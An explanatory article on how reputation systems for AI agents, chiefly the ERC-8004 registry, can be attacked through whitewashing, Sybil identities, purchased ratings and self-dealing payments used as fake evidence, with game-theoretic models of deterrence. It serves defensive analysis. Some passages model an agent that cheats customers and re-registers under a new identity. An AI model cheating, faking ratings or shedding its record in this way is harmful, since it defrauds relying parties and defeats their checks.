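# Whitewashing, bought reputations and fabricated evidence: attacks on reputation systems for AI agents

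## How agent reputation systems work and where they can be attacked

A reputation system records feedback or other evidence about how its participants have behaved and turns that record into a signal, usually a score, that others use to decide whom to trust. eBay's seller ratings are a familiar example. In January 2026, a public reputation system for AI agents opened on the Ethereum blockchain. An AI agent here is an AI system that acts, transacts or provides services under an identity that others can see. Its principal is the person or organisation that controls it and could be held responsible for it. The relying party is the person or agent that consults the reputation before making a decision.

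A principal can defeat a reputation system in three ways: it can abandon an identity with a bad record and register a new one, pay for a good record, or fabricate the evidence that records are based on. All three attacks occurred in online marketplaces and file-sharing networks long before AI agents did any business, and economists and computer scientists have studied them since about 2000.

### Why a stranger's past matters

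Suppose an agent needs last month's shipping data for a port and finds thirty other agents offering it at similar prices and with similar descriptions. It has to pay before it sees the data, and it may not discover errors until weeks later. The contracts, known brands and lawyers that a company could rely on when buying from another company don't help much when the purchase is worth a few cents and the seller is in an unknown country.

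Purchases by software are already common. A protocol called x402 lets software pay for web services inside an ordinary web request. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), a proposal for limiting what agents can lose to dishonest sellers, reports that x402 handled more than 160 million payments by agents in the year before June 2026. In these markets, an agent can choose a seller and pay it without a human reviewing the choice.

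Google's A2A protocol lets agents find and message one another, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that both define how two parties communicate but leave trust to whoever builds on them. Website certificates don't fill this gap. A certificate shows that a server belongs to a certain domain, but this is little evidence that the domain's owner delivers what customers pay for. A record of the owner's past dealings gives more direct evidence.

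Such a record helps the relying party predict how the next deal will go. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, measure the success of a reputation system by how accurate those predictions are. The record also gives principals a reason to behave, because a bad one loses them future business and a good one lets them charge more. Hoffman and colleagues cite research on online marketplaces in which sellers' good reputations earned them higher prices. The prospect of higher prices also gives principals a reason to fake a good record.

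### The four steps, and ERC-8004

Every reputation system goes through four steps. It issues identities that records can be attached to, collects feedback or evidence about those identities, and aggregates it into a score or some other summary. A relying party then acts on the result by hiring, paying or refusing the agent.

Hoffman and colleagues further divide the middle of this process into formulation (the mathematical rule for turning input into a score), calculation (the algorithm that carries out the rule) and dissemination (the means of getting the score to those who need it). In their simplest example, each piece of feedback counts as +1 or −1 and an identity's reputation is the sum. Even the choice of input affects security. A system that accepts only positive feedback is immune to smears, but its honest members have no way to report a participant who is praising itself.

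ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard behind the system that opened in January, is a working example of the four steps. An ERC is a proposed common rule for programs on Ethereum, which is a blockchain. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together and whose past entries nobody can edit without being noticed. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) set out the first draft of *ERC-8004* in August 2025. The standard went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and within days on two cheaper chains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. It defines three registries, each a program on the chain that anyone can read and can write to within its rules.

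The first of them, the Identity Registry, issues a new agent number to anyone who calls it and pays the network's transaction fee. The number is a token of the kind people use for digital collectibles, so its owner can transfer it to someone else. The token points to a registration file, normally stored off the chain, that lists the agent's name, description, services and the web addresses where others can reach it. The owner can replace this file at any time, or never supply one. The owner is an address, which is an account controlled by a secret cryptographic key. Creating an address costs nothing and requires no name.

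Each feedback record in the Reputation Registry holds the rated agent's ID number, the address of the client giving the rating, a numeric value with a count of decimal places, and two free-form tags that say what the value measures. According to Quicknode's developer guide *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry*, the rating is the value divided by ten to the power of the decimals, so a value of 9,950 with two decimals means 99.5. The scale isn't fixed, so one client may give a score out of a hundred while another reports response time or monthly revenue. The record can also point to a file with more detail, such as the task the agent performed and a proof of payment, but both the file and the proof are optional. A client can later revoke its feedback, which marks the record as withdrawn without deleting it, and anyone may attach a reply.

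The rules on who may give feedback have changed as the standard developed. In the first draft, an agent that accepted a task authorised the client to rate it. A later draft published by Ethereum required this permission to be signed and warned that this would only partly keep out fake ratings. An agent could also withhold permission from a customer likely to complain. The live registry requires no permission. According to Xiong and colleagues, a reviewer needs no deposit, registration or previous dealings with the agent. The one remaining restriction is that the registry rejects ratings from the agent's owner or from an operator, meaning an address that the owner has authorised to manage the agent.

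That rule compares addresses, so an owner can get around it by opening a second address and rating the agent from there. The registry has no way to detect this.

The Validation Registry records independent checks of an agent's work. An agent's owner asks a named validator to examine a job, and the validator records a verdict. The validator might run the job again after putting down a deposit, which it loses if its verdict is false. It might instead rely on a mathematical proof that a particular model produced the output, or on a signed report from a protected area of a computer chip. The registry is meant to provide strong assurance for high-value work. But when Xiong and colleagues closed their data collection on 13 May 2026, they had found no confirmed deployment of it on the three main networks, and anyone deciding whether to trust an agent there had little besides feedback to rely on.

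Aggregation is mostly left open. The registry offers a function that averages ratings, but the caller has to supply a list of the reviewers to include and can restrict the average to certain tags. For n selected ratings the result is the ordinary mean:

score = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

An agent therefore has no official score. Suppose an agent has three ratings of 40, 50 and 60 from established customers and seven ratings of 100 from addresses nobody has seen before. Its average is 85 if a caller includes every rating, but 50 if the caller includes only those from the established customers. The caller needs to know which reviewers to include, and the standard leaves that problem to outside services that would rate the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that no such services existed yet.

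The standard also doesn't cover payments or penalties, so any decision to take a validator's deposit has to be enforced by the validator's own scheme. According to Ethereum's draft, cryptography can tie a registration file to an agent but cannot guarantee that the advertised abilities work or are harmless. Such a minimal design is reasonable because developers disagree about how to score agents, and a public record in a shared format lets them try different methods on the same data. But the registry's designers warned against relying on the plain average of an agent's scores as a verdict.

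How much an attacker can gain depends on the last step, when the relying party acts on the result. Zhang and colleagues note that if an agent pays more to sellers with higher scores, anyone who can inflate a score can also increase the agent's losses, and nothing in the registry caps them. The same false rating does little harm to a relying party who risks ten cents on a first purchase.

### The identity in the registry and the principal behind it

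A registry records an agent's identity as a number, an owner's address and a file, but a relying party usually wants to know about the principal, who decides how the agent behaves and profits from cheating. Identities and principals can fail to match in several ways.

One principal can hold many identities, sometimes for ordinary reasons. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* describes its developer's own agent, which runs on three blockchains and so has three ID numbers and three separate reputations. No chain holds proof that these belong to the same agent. A registration file can list an agent's identities elsewhere, but the list is the owner's unverified statement.

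An address can also hold identities for many principals. Xiong and colleagues traced 6,975 agent tokens on Base to one platform's registration account, which then transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. Another project keeps 605 tokens, each linked to a separate service, in a shared contract. Anyone counting owners on the day of registration would have mistaken either one for a single very large operator. Ownership is still concentrated, with the top 1% of wallets on Ethereum holding 58.5% of registered agents.

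Finally, an agent's identity can change owners and keep its ratings. The identity is a transferable token, so it can be sold. The transfer clears the address that receives the agent's earnings, but the ratings stay because the registry files them under the agent's number, which doesn't change.

This gap matters when reading figures for the size of the agent economy. Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 registrations and about 155,000 feedback records on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. Zhang and colleagues, using data from the tracking site 8004scan, put total registrations at more than 550,000 by early October. ASPERN, a commercial data service that covers a wider set of chains, showed 588,846 on the live counter on its *Pulse* page on 8 October, which roughly matches 8004scan. ASPERN's *The autonomous share of capital* gave the count as 1,680,013 by 29 October, and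 its *Where anyone was rated* reported 2,361,344 registrations and 912,753 ratings in early December.

The October jump is suspicious. In those three weeks, the counter's totals rose by about 1.09 million registrations and about 1.06 million owner addresses, so nearly every new registration came with a new owner address. The number of registrations with a readable description rose by only about 6,000. It seems far more likely that a small number of parties created addresses in bulk than that a million people or companies each registered one agent without describing it. The cause is unclear, though, and the figures after early October come from this counter alone. Smaller counts also differ between sources. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Agents on Base Mainnet* listed 36,305 agents on Base in June, well below the 50,985 that Xiong and colleagues had found there in May.

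There are far fewer working agents than registrations. In the May data, only 3% of identities on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had both a valid registration file and at least one declared service. Few identities have much of a rating history either. ASPERN's December figures show ratings for 236,855 identities, about a tenth of the total, and 92% of those had exactly one rater. A relying party who looks up an agent at random will probably find no ratings, and any they do find will probably come from a single address.

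### Why fake identities are so hard to rule out

Sybil identities appear to belong to separate parties, but one principal secretly controls them all. The name comes from a 1973 book about a woman treated for multiple personalities. John Douceur, then a researcher at Microsoft, gave the standard argument about them in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). He was considering networks that protect a file by keeping copies on several computers. This protection fails if one computer is posing as all the others.

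A participant in an open network learns about the others only through the messages they send. Without a trusted authority to verify identities, it has two ways to check that two identities belong to different parties. It can test them itself by giving each a task that uses up a resource such as computing power, storage or bandwidth, or it can rely on identities it has already accepted to vouch for them.

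Direct tests fail because participants have unequal resources, so an attacker with the computing power of a hundred minimally equipped participants can pass under a hundred names. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can pass under any number of names by reusing the same machine. Vouching fails once the attacker controls enough accepted identities to meet the threshold, since those can vouch for as many new ones as the attacker likes. Even an attacker with modest equipment can reach that threshold if honest participants run their tests at different times, by satisfying one participant under one name and another under a second, and collecting endorsements for both.

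Without a central authority, a network can exclude Sybils only if its participants have nearly equal resources and it tests all of them at the same moment. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for a large network and concluded that, in practice, Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority. The authority may be easy to overlook. For example, a network that tells its members apart by internet address relies on the organizations that assign those addresses.

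ERC-8004 was designed so that nobody could censor identifiers, and it therefore has no authority that checks who is registering. The only barrier is the transaction fee, which an applicant can pay at any time and as often as it likes. Bulk registration is routine. On Ethereum, Xiong and colleagues found 446 transactions that together created 15,607 agents, almost half of that chain's total. Many of these registrations may be innocent, but an attacker can also register agents in bulk.

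Douceur proved that an attacker can create many identities, but did not establish whether doing so benefits the attacker. A registry can make identities harder to obtain or tie agents to their principals, and a relying party can give no weight to identities it has no reason to trust. These measures also burden honest newcomers.

### Where the three attacks strike

Whitewashing means abandoning an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. It attacks the first step, issuing identities. Even if every rating is true and the averaging is flawless, the relying party gets no warning, because the bad record belongs to an identity that nobody uses any more. ERC-8004 keeps its history permanently, but that does not prevent whitewashing, because the principal behind agent 500 can leave that record behind and trade as agent 90,000.

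Reputation purchase means paying for a good record, and it takes two forms. Buying an established identity exploits the first step, at the point where the identity changes hands. The ratings may be genuine, but they describe the seller's conduct. Buying favourable ratings corrupts the second step, the collection of feedback, without changing the identity. The raters may be Sybils, or they may be real, separate people who accept money or favourable ratings in return. The second case is collusion, which even a perfect identity check would not stop.

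Fabricated evidence also enters at the second step, where the attacker fakes the events or documents that are supposed to make a rating believable. The simplest method is self-dealing, in which a principal uses one of its identities to buy from another and presents the sale as real business. For example, an ERC-8004 feedback file can include the reference number of an x402 payment, which anyone can look up on the chain. The payment is real, but it shows only that money moved between two addresses. If one principal owns both, it keeps the money and spends little more than the fees. A more elaborate method, evidence laundering, passes false evidence through a signature, a summary or a second source to hide its origin and make it look reliable.

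None of these attacks has to break the formula in the third step, but how much they achieve depends on that formula. A plain average that counts every address equally gives an attacker more influence with each new address, whereas a rule that counts only reviewers with some link to the relying party may give a thousand new addresses no weight. The choice of rule already matters in practice, because Xiong and colleagues flagged most of the reviewers on all three chains as showing coordinated Sybil behaviour.

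A whitewasher needs Sybil identities one after another, and a principal faking customers needs many at once, so controls on registration can hinder both attacks. These controls do much less against the sale of an old identity or paid praise from real people.

Hoffman and colleagues sort attacks on reputation systems into five classes by the attacker's goal. In self-promotion, attackers falsely raise their own reputation. In whitewashing, they escape the consequences of abuse by repairing their reputation. In slander, they file false reports to lower someone else's reputation. In orchestrated attacks, a group combines several strategies. For instance, some members behave well to build up credit while others cheat, and they later swap roles. Denial of service attacks stop the system from calculating or delivering reputations.

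Under this scheme, most bought ratings and fabricated evidence count as self-promotion, or as orchestrated attacks when a group divides the work. Buying an established identity is harder to classify because the buyer gains a reputation without falsifying any feedback. If the buyer is leaving a bad record behind, the effect is the same as whitewashing, except that the buyer starts with an established reputation. The scheme dates from a time when file-sharing networks were the main concern and identities that owners could sell as tokens were not typical.

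Slander can use the same false reviewers and invented dealings as inflation, but to lower a competitor's score instead of raising the attacker's. An average is as easy to lower as to raise. The one difference in ERC-8004 is that owners and operators are banned from rating their own agent but can still rate a rival's.

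## Escaping a bad record by registering again

Whitewashing is possible even when every account is properly authenticated. A buyer can be certain it is dealing with the account "seller2" but cannot tell that the same principal ran "seller1", which took its customers' money last month. Jose Such, in *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models* (2013), traces the problem to this inability to link two identities. It also makes successful whitewashing hard to measure, because anyone counting cases would have to link the accounts that the victims could not.

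### Ways to start afresh

The cheapest way to escape a bad record is to create a new key. In ERC-8004, this gives the principal a new address and, for one transaction fee, a new agent number. The empty record is unlikely to attract attention, since most registered identities have no ratings either.

Starting again is easier for software than for a human trader. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can save what it has learned to storage, and a new agent started from the same configuration inherits it. The principal can therefore abandon a bad record without losing what the old agent learned. A relying party can't easily recognise the new agent by its description. Xiong and colleagues found usable descriptions for 98,702 agents but only 14,530 distinct texts among them, and the 50 most common texts covered 77.3% of the agents. Two agents with the same description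 may be one principal's old and new identities, or unrelated agents whose principals used the same template.

ERC-8004 files ratings under the agent's number, so changing the agent's name doesn't remove them. To escape them, the principal has to register the renamed agent, perhaps as "version 2", under a new number. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes the same gap on eBay, where feedback followed a member through a change of user name, but a member with a new email address could register again without any trace of the earlier comments.

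A registry that checks businesses instead of keys makes a fresh start slower, but a principal can still form a new company and register the agent through it. The company being checked is then real but has no history. The principal can also move the agent to a platform where the old record doesn't follow. Xiong and colleagues compared the scores of agents registered on more than one blockchain and found no significant correlation between them. Incompatible rating scales may explain part of this, but a relying party on one chain still learns little from a score on another.

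### When a changed agent is a new agent

Many developers have legitimate reasons to register an agent again. They replace models, rewrite prompts and sell products, so last year's ratings may be a poor guide to the current agent. It therefore matters which changes count as making an agent new.

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, define an agent by what persists: an identity record, a private memory, and a "body" of code, prompts, tools and policies. They treat the language model, the software that runs it and the host machine as replaceable, so an agent that switches models is still the same agent. A properly authorised change to its prompt creates a new revision of that agent, but a copy under independent control is a new agent. In their own tests, an agent kept its identity, memory and task history when they moved it to another machine and from Codex to Claude.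 An identifier alone isn't enough to tell agents apart, because copying an agent's files to a second server produces two agents with the same identifier. They therefore also require a traceable history and a rule about who has the authority to continue it.

This definition helps an owner more than a customer. Zhao and Zhao do not claim that an agent behaves the same after its model changes, and customers pay for its behaviour. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes a test. The tester first runs the unchanged agent in two sessions to measure how much its behaviour ordinarily varies, then swaps the model and has an independent model score the results. The agent's identity has drifted if the difference after the swap exceeds the ordinary variation. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) takes a stricter approach, in which replacing the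 model behind an unchanged advertisement cancels the earlier evidence and the agent must be validated again.

If that rule covered the whole record, a principal could whitewash it by swapping the model, announcing version 2 and waiting for the bad ratings to expire. It makes more sense to treat each rating according to what it is evidence of. The accuracy of an agent's translations depends on its model and prompt, so accuracy ratings should lose weight when either changes. Taking payment and delivering nothing is usually the principal's doing, so a complaint about it stays relevant for as long as the same principal is in charge.

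When an agent changes owner, its output may be identical the next day, but someone else now decides whether to cheat. Tests of behaviour can't detect this change. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), a benchmark of how faithfully agents keep to a declared identity, explicitly excludes proving that two running agents belong to the same principal.

To weigh ratings in this way, a relying party has to know which part of the agent changed. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should tie together its operator, service address, model or software version, authority over a wallet, permitted tasks and past behaviour. ERC-8004 requires far less, and its registry doesn't verify an owner's claim that the model is new. A relying party usually can't tell an upgraded agent or an honest newcomer from a returning cheat, so it has to choose one policy for all three.

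### Friedman and Resnick's game

Friedman and Resnick studied that choice in a model of an online community with M members. In each period, members meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If both defect, each earns 0. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other loses 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma because a member earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

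After each period, a share α of the members leaves and the same number of newcomers joins, so a member stays for 1/α periods on average. Everyone can see each identifier's full and accurate history. Members who take a new identifier look exactly like newcomers.

If identifiers are permanent, punishing individual cheats is enough to deter cheating. Suppose members defect against anyone who broke the rules in the previous period and cooperate with everyone else. A cheat gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next period if it is still in the community, which has probability 1 − α. Cheating brings no expected net gain if 2(1 − α) is at least 1, so everyone cooperates as long as no more than half the members leave each period.

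Free identifiers break this arrangement. The cheat gains 1, takes a new name and enjoys the cooperation that members extend to newcomers.

Collective punishment would stop cheats from escaping the consequences by registering again, but it breaks down when members make mistakes. Suppose that one defection by anyone causes all members to defect from then on. Even under a new name, the cheat can expect to lose 1 in each of its remaining periods, or (1 − α)/α in total, which again outweighs the gain if α is at most one half. But in a community of 10,000 where each action goes wrong with a probability of 0.1%, about ten mistakes happen every period, and the first one ends cooperation for good. Limiting the punishment to a few periods doesn't help, because new mistakes keep triggering it. A single malicious member could also cause the collapse on purpose.

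Making newcomers pay dues is the solution that still works when members make mistakes. When a newcomer meets an established member in good standing, the newcomer cooperates and the established member defects with some probability q, without losing its good standing. In all other meetings between members in good standing, both cooperate. Anyone who breaks these rules does best to take a new identifier and pay the dues again.

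The probability q has to be just high enough to make this unattractive. A cheat gains 1 today. If it is still in the community in the next period, it returns as a newcomer. With probability 1 − α it meets an established member, whose defection costs it 2. With probability α it meets another newcomer and misses the extra 1 that it could have taken as an established member. The expected loss is therefore (1 − α) × q × (2 − α), and setting this equal to the gain of 1 gives, for a large community with very few mistakes:

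q = 1 / ((1 − α)(2 − α))

The cost to the community follows from this. The chance that a randomly chosen member is established and is facing a newcomer is α(1 − α). Multiplying by q shows that a share α/(2 − α) of all actions are defections, and each defection lowers the pair's total earnings by 1. Full cooperation would earn each member 1 per period, so:

average payoff = 1 − α/(2 − α)

If a tenth of the members leave each period, established members defect against newcomers about 58% of the time and the community loses 5.3% of what full cooperation would earn. If a quarter leave, the loss is 14.3%. Members bear this loss when they first join. With α = 0.1, a newcomer loses about 1.05 in its first period and recovers about half of this later by collecting dues from others, or less if it leaves early.

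### Why better treatment of newcomers fails

Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does appreciably better. For any α below 0.3, and any average payoff above 1 − α/(2 − α), no equilibrium reaches that payoff once mistakes are rare enough and the community is large enough relative to the mistake rate. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no member gains by switching to another strategy.

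The proof first deals with schemes that adjust the treatment of newcomers to recent events. For example, members might waive the dues after a period with no defections. In the community of 10,000 with ten mistakes per period, that would happen about once in 22,000 periods. More generally, when a large community already has many accidental defections, one deliberate defection barely changes how newcomers are treated in the next period. A member considering cheating can therefore ignore the effect of its defection on how it will be treated when it returns as a newcomer.

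Only the gap between what established members and newcomers can expect to gain can therefore deter cheating. A newcomer who could gain 1 by defecting must expect to lose at least that much by having to start over. Since it may leave before then, being established has to be worth at least 1/(1 − α) more than being new. The least wasteful way to create this gap is for established members to defect against newcomers, because the newcomer loses 2 but the established member gains 1. If newcomers instead had to begin with low-stakes deals among themselves, they would lose value that nobody else received. For the same reason, in the model, it is less wasteful for a new seller to offer a discount than to wait for customers to try it with tiny orders.

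The dues in the model match common practice. Friedman and Resnick mention that eBay sellers waited for a new buyer's check to clear before shipping, and that new sellers had to accept lower prices. In online trades of cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation sent their card first. Newcomers can also face more personal distrust. After a member of an online support group for parents of premature babies turned out to be an impostor, many parents stopped posting and the group began checking that members really had such a child, which put off some newcomers.

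The theorem assumes that all encounters are worth the same, that members don't choose their partners or when to leave, and that the history is accurate. Friedman and Resnick also assume that new identifiers are free, so their result doesn't apply where a registry charges a large enough entry fee or gives each principal only one identifier. Members in their model must keep or discard a whole record, whereas in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) players keep their identities and can erase individual entries. Partners in the 2024 model can't see how long a player has been active, but in equilibrium they can infer it from the record, so an unusually short record is a reason for caution.

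### How much help can strangers get?

*The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* (Feldman and Chuang, 2005) examines whether cooperative members will survive if whitewashers earn more and others copy them. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that earn above the average spread through the population.

Feldman and Chuang began with tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates on first meeting and then copies the other player's last move. It is known to do well against constant defectors when players have permanent identities and are likely to meet again. A whitewasher defects every time and changes its name after each encounter, so tit-for-tat players always treat it as a stranger and cooperate. With the payoffs Feldman and Chuang used, it earns 5 per round, while two tit-for-tat players earn 3 each. Whitewashers still earn more if tit-for-tat players cooperate with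 strangers only some of the time, at any probability above zero. A high enough cost for each new identity makes tit-for-tat effective again.

Shared records do better. In Feldman and Chuang's second model, a donor can give up c to provide someone else with a larger benefit b. Discriminators help anyone whose last recorded action was to help, and they help strangers with probability p. Whitewashers never help and are always strangers. If half the population starts with a good record, discriminators can win only if p is below one half, and often it has to be much lower. For example, if b is 3, c is 1, 90% of the population are discriminators, their records are visible 80% of the time, and a generation lasts ten rounds on average, Feldman and Chuang's formula requires p to be below about 0.18.

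Longer interaction makes the problem worse. In this example, the limit rises to about 0.26 when each generation has two rounds instead of ten. Ordinary defectors do worse over time because more of them acquire bad records, but whitewashers never acquire one. The limits also depend on the records agents start with. If everyone starts with a good record, discriminators can win with p above one half, and if everyone starts with a bad one, whitewashers always win.

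Once the whitewashers are gone, the average payoff is p(b − c)/2, so a population that helps strangers 18% of the time earns only 18% of what it could. That is a loss of 82%, compared with 5% in Friedman and Resnick's example. One reason is that Feldman and Chuang's discriminators get a bad record whenever they refuse help, even to a stranger, and others then refuse to help them. In Friedman and Resnick's model, an established member who defects against a newcomer as the rules require stays in good standing. A reputation system that records why a member refused would avoid some of this loss, but it would also have to check the reasons.

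File-sharing networks face the same conflict. *Avoiding Whitewashing in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Resource Sharing Network* (Gupta and Singh, 2013) models a network where scores run from 0 to 1 and members with higher scores are more likely to get the files they request. If the average score is 0.5 and identities are free, members benefit more from whitewashing than from sharing when newcomers start with a score above 0.036. At 0.036, a newcomer has about one request in ten filled, compared with about six in ten for an average member.

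Gupta and Singh propose adjusting the starting score to the amount of whitewashing. Nobody can identify whitewashers directly, so their method estimates the number by taking all arrivals and subtracting network growth and the number of members who left in good standing. If the growth figure is accurate, the remainder is the number of members who left with low scores. The method therefore can't distinguish a cheat who came back from one who gave up and was replaced by an honest newcomer. It would be even harder to apply to ERC-8004, where an abandoned identity stays registered and looks the same as an idle one.

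### When a good reputation makes cheating pay

Every encounter in Friedman and Resnick's game is worth the same, so an established member can take no more from a partner than a newcomer can. In real markets, sellers with better records get larger orders. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) builds a model around this difference. It describes the choices as the agent's, but the principal can equally be the one who decides to cheat and start again.

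Reputation in their model has a level F, the average score, and a maturity M, which measures how much recent evidence supports that score. Both run from 0 to 1. Together they determine v, the value of the business customers entrust to the agent in each period. In the numerical examples, v is the square root of F × M, so an agent with a score of 0.9 attracts business worth 0.9 if its maturity is also 0.9, but only 0.3 if its maturity is 0.1.

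In each period, the principal chooses whether its agent works honestly or cheats. If the agent works honestly, the principal earns a fee f for each unit of business and decides how much to spend on quality, which improves later ratings. If the agent cheats, the principal takes a share θ of the business, pays a reset cost and starts again with almost no reputation. The discount factor β is the value today of one unit of income in the next period. It is closer to 1 when customers arrive more often, because the next fee then comes sooner.

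The trade-off is easiest to see in the limiting case where reputation moves so slowly that the principal can treat it as constant, and where there is no stake to lose. Spending on quality achieves nothing in that case, so permanent honesty is worth f × v / (1 − β). Cheating brings θ × v at once, less the reset cost, plus whatever the principal can earn from its new starting position. An extra unit of business therefore adds f/(1 − β) to the value of honesty and θ to the value of cheating. Temptation rises with reputation when θ is the larger of the two, that is, when

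θ(1 − β) > f

Gatta and colleagues set θ at 0.7 and f at 0.06, so cheating once earns the principal about as much as twelve periods of fees. The condition then holds when β is below about 0.914. A better reputation makes cheating more attractive relative to honesty below that value and less attractive above it.

Whether an agent does better by cheating also depends on the reset cost. Gatta and colleagues set this cost at 0.05, and both the level and the maturity of a new identity at 0.01. If β is 0.9, honesty is worth 0.6v, while cheating once and then working honestly under a new identity is worth 0.7v − 0.045. Cheating is therefore the better choice once v exceeds about 0.45. An agent with a score of 0.9 falls just short of this threshold at a maturity of 0.2 but exceeds it at 0.3. A customer who prefers established sellers would be choosing the ones with a reason to cheat. If β is 0.95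 instead, honesty is the better choice at every level of reputation.

With no reset cost, the same formulas make cheating the better strategy at every level when β is 0.9. When β is 0.95, established agents remain honest, but a principal whose agent attracts business at a level below about 0.27 does better by repeatedly cheating and returning under a new identity. The limiting case probably exaggerates this last effect, because it gives an honest newcomer no chance to build a reputation.

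Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically, with reputation changing over time and quality costing money. When each period's events had a weight of only 0.001 in the record, the boundary between honesty and cheating almost matched the one from the limiting case. At a β of 0.9, temptation rose with reputation, and honesty was more profitable at some reputation levels and cheating at others. As they raised the weight to 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, the boundary moved away from the simple formula, and temptation no longer always rose with reputation. Higher values of β generally narrowed the range of reputations at which cheating was profitable. The 0.914 threshold is therefore a useful guide when records change slowly, but less useful when a few recent ratings can greatly change a score.

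In the model, agents that always remain honest put in less effort as their score rises, because further improvement brings in less extra business. They put in more effort as they mature, because a longer record makes each improvement in the score worth more.

### Why a surviving record can tempt more than a reset

Gatta and colleagues show that cheating can be more attractive when an agent has to keep its old identity, even though the bad rating stays attached to it. Suppose an agent has a score and a maturity of 0.9, and each period's events have a weight of 0.1. If it cheats and keeps its identity, its score falls to 0.81 but its maturity hardly changes, so its business falls only from 0.9 to about 0.86. Starting again under a new identity would reduce its business to 0.01. The principal gains the same amount from cheating either way, but its future income is far higher if the agent keeps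 most of its old record.

The proof compares the two outcomes while holding the value of each future reputation fixed. In the full numerical solution, this value can differ between the two systems, but cheating was still generally profitable at fewer reputation levels under a complete reset. The result depends on how much of the old record survives misconduct. If one proven theft reduced an agent's business to almost nothing, keeping the identity would be no better for the cheat than replacing it.

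The model assigns one of these outcomes to every cheat, but in an open registry the principal can choose. It can keep its identity if a bad rating does little damage and abandon it if the damage is severe. Heavier penalties on the record therefore deter cheating only until a new identity becomes the better option. Beyond that point, deterrence depends on how much the principal would lose by starting again. Customers can also reduce θ, the share that a cheat can take. ERC-8183, a proposed Ethereum standard, does this by holding the client's payment until an evaluator accepts the work, although the client then has to trust the evaluator.

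Gatta and colleagues chose their parameters for illustration and have not yet fitted the model to market data. They also leave out raters who lie, differences between customers, and random variation in feedback. Like the earlier models, theirs follows a principal that uses one identity at a time. A principal with several identities could cheat with one while the others went on earning, or could establish replacements before it needed them. And if a new identity can choose its trading partners, it can pay its dues to the principal's older identities, so the principal loses almost nothing.

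## Making identities costly or lasting

To stop whitewashing, a registry can make new identities expensive or old ones hard to leave. Because the registry can't tell returning cheats from honest newcomers, most of these controls burden the newcomers too. The burden varies widely, and only some controls ever let newcomers recover what they gave up.

### Low starting trust

The simplest control is to give newcomers low scores, small orders or poor terms until they have a record. Each relying party can apply it alone, without a central authority or payment system. Friedman and Resnick proved that a community with free identifiers can do little better.

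Vu, Zhang and Aberer (2014), in *Using Identity Premium for Honesty Enforcement and Whitewashing Prevention*, object that a low starting score can trap honest newcomers, because few customers choose them and they get little chance to improve it. The problem would be severe in ERC-8004, where about nine identities in ten have no ratings. A relying party that refused to deal with unrated agents would rule out most of the registry, including nearly every honest newcomer. Established principals who lose the secret key to their agent's address and have to register again are also treated as newcomers.

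A community can soften this policy by treating strangers according to how recent strangers behaved. Vu and colleagues report that this worked well in simulations of file sharing when turnover was fairly low. But in an open registry, it could also let a principal keep competitors out by registering a few hundred agents and having them all cheat, so that the community distrusts every later newcomer.

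### Entry fees

An entry fee lets members treat newcomers well from the first day, because a cheat who returns under a new name has to pay again. A fee only moves money from one party to another, whereas a slow registration procedure wastes everyone's time.

Friedman and Resnick considered sharing the fees equally among current members, so that a member who stays for the average time gets the whole fee back. But members who expect to leave early lose money, and others have a reason to stay after they have lost interest. The second problem would be worse with software, because an idle agent can stay registered indefinitely at almost no cost and its principal would keep collecting a share of other people's fees.

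If the registry keeps the fees or gives them away, the difficulty is that people differ in how much a given sum matters to them. Friedman and Resnick illustrate this with members who stay for ten periods on average and value money very differently. A poor member counts each unit of the fee in full, and a wealthy one counts it at a hundredth. If everyone cooperates, membership is worth 10 in total. Cheating once gains 1, and the cheat has a 90% chance of still being in the community when the next fee is due. To deter a wealthy member, the fee F must satisfy

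0.9 × 0.01 × F ≥ 1

which requires a fee of about 111. A poor member would be deterred from cheating by a fee of just over 1 and won't join at all if the fee is above 10. No single fee can both admit the poor members and deter the wealthy ones.

The model of Gatta and colleagues shows that differences in business size cause the same problem. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and reputation hardly changes from one period to the next, which is the model's limiting case. The principal of an agent that attracts the maximum business of 1 per period then gives up cheating only if starting again costs at least 0.105, about a tenth of one period's business. A new agent starts with business of 0.01. If it never attracted more, its lifetime fees would be worth 0.006 today, about one-eighteenth of that charge. Most honest newcomers can expect to grow, but they would have to pay the charge long before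 they did.

### Stakes that a cheat forfeits

A stake is a deposit that the agent's principal gets back unless someone proves misconduct. Forfeiting the deposit is called slashing. Since an honest principal recovers the money, a registry can ask for much more than it could charge as a fee. It can also set the stake in proportion to the business an agent handles, so a newcomer with few customers deposits little.

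Gatta and colleagues calculate how large the stake would have to be if the principal cared only about the current period. Let s be the stake as a share of the business entrusted to the agent, and c the reset cost. When business is at its maximum of 1 and locking up money costs nothing, cheating stops paying in the current period if the share θ that a cheat takes, less the stake and the reset cost, is no more than the honest fee f:

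θ − s − c ≤ f

With θ = 0.7, c = 0.05 and f = 0.06, the stake has to be at least 0.7 − 0.05 − 0.06 = 0.59, or 59% of the business. An agent trusted with $10,000 would need to deposit $5,900.

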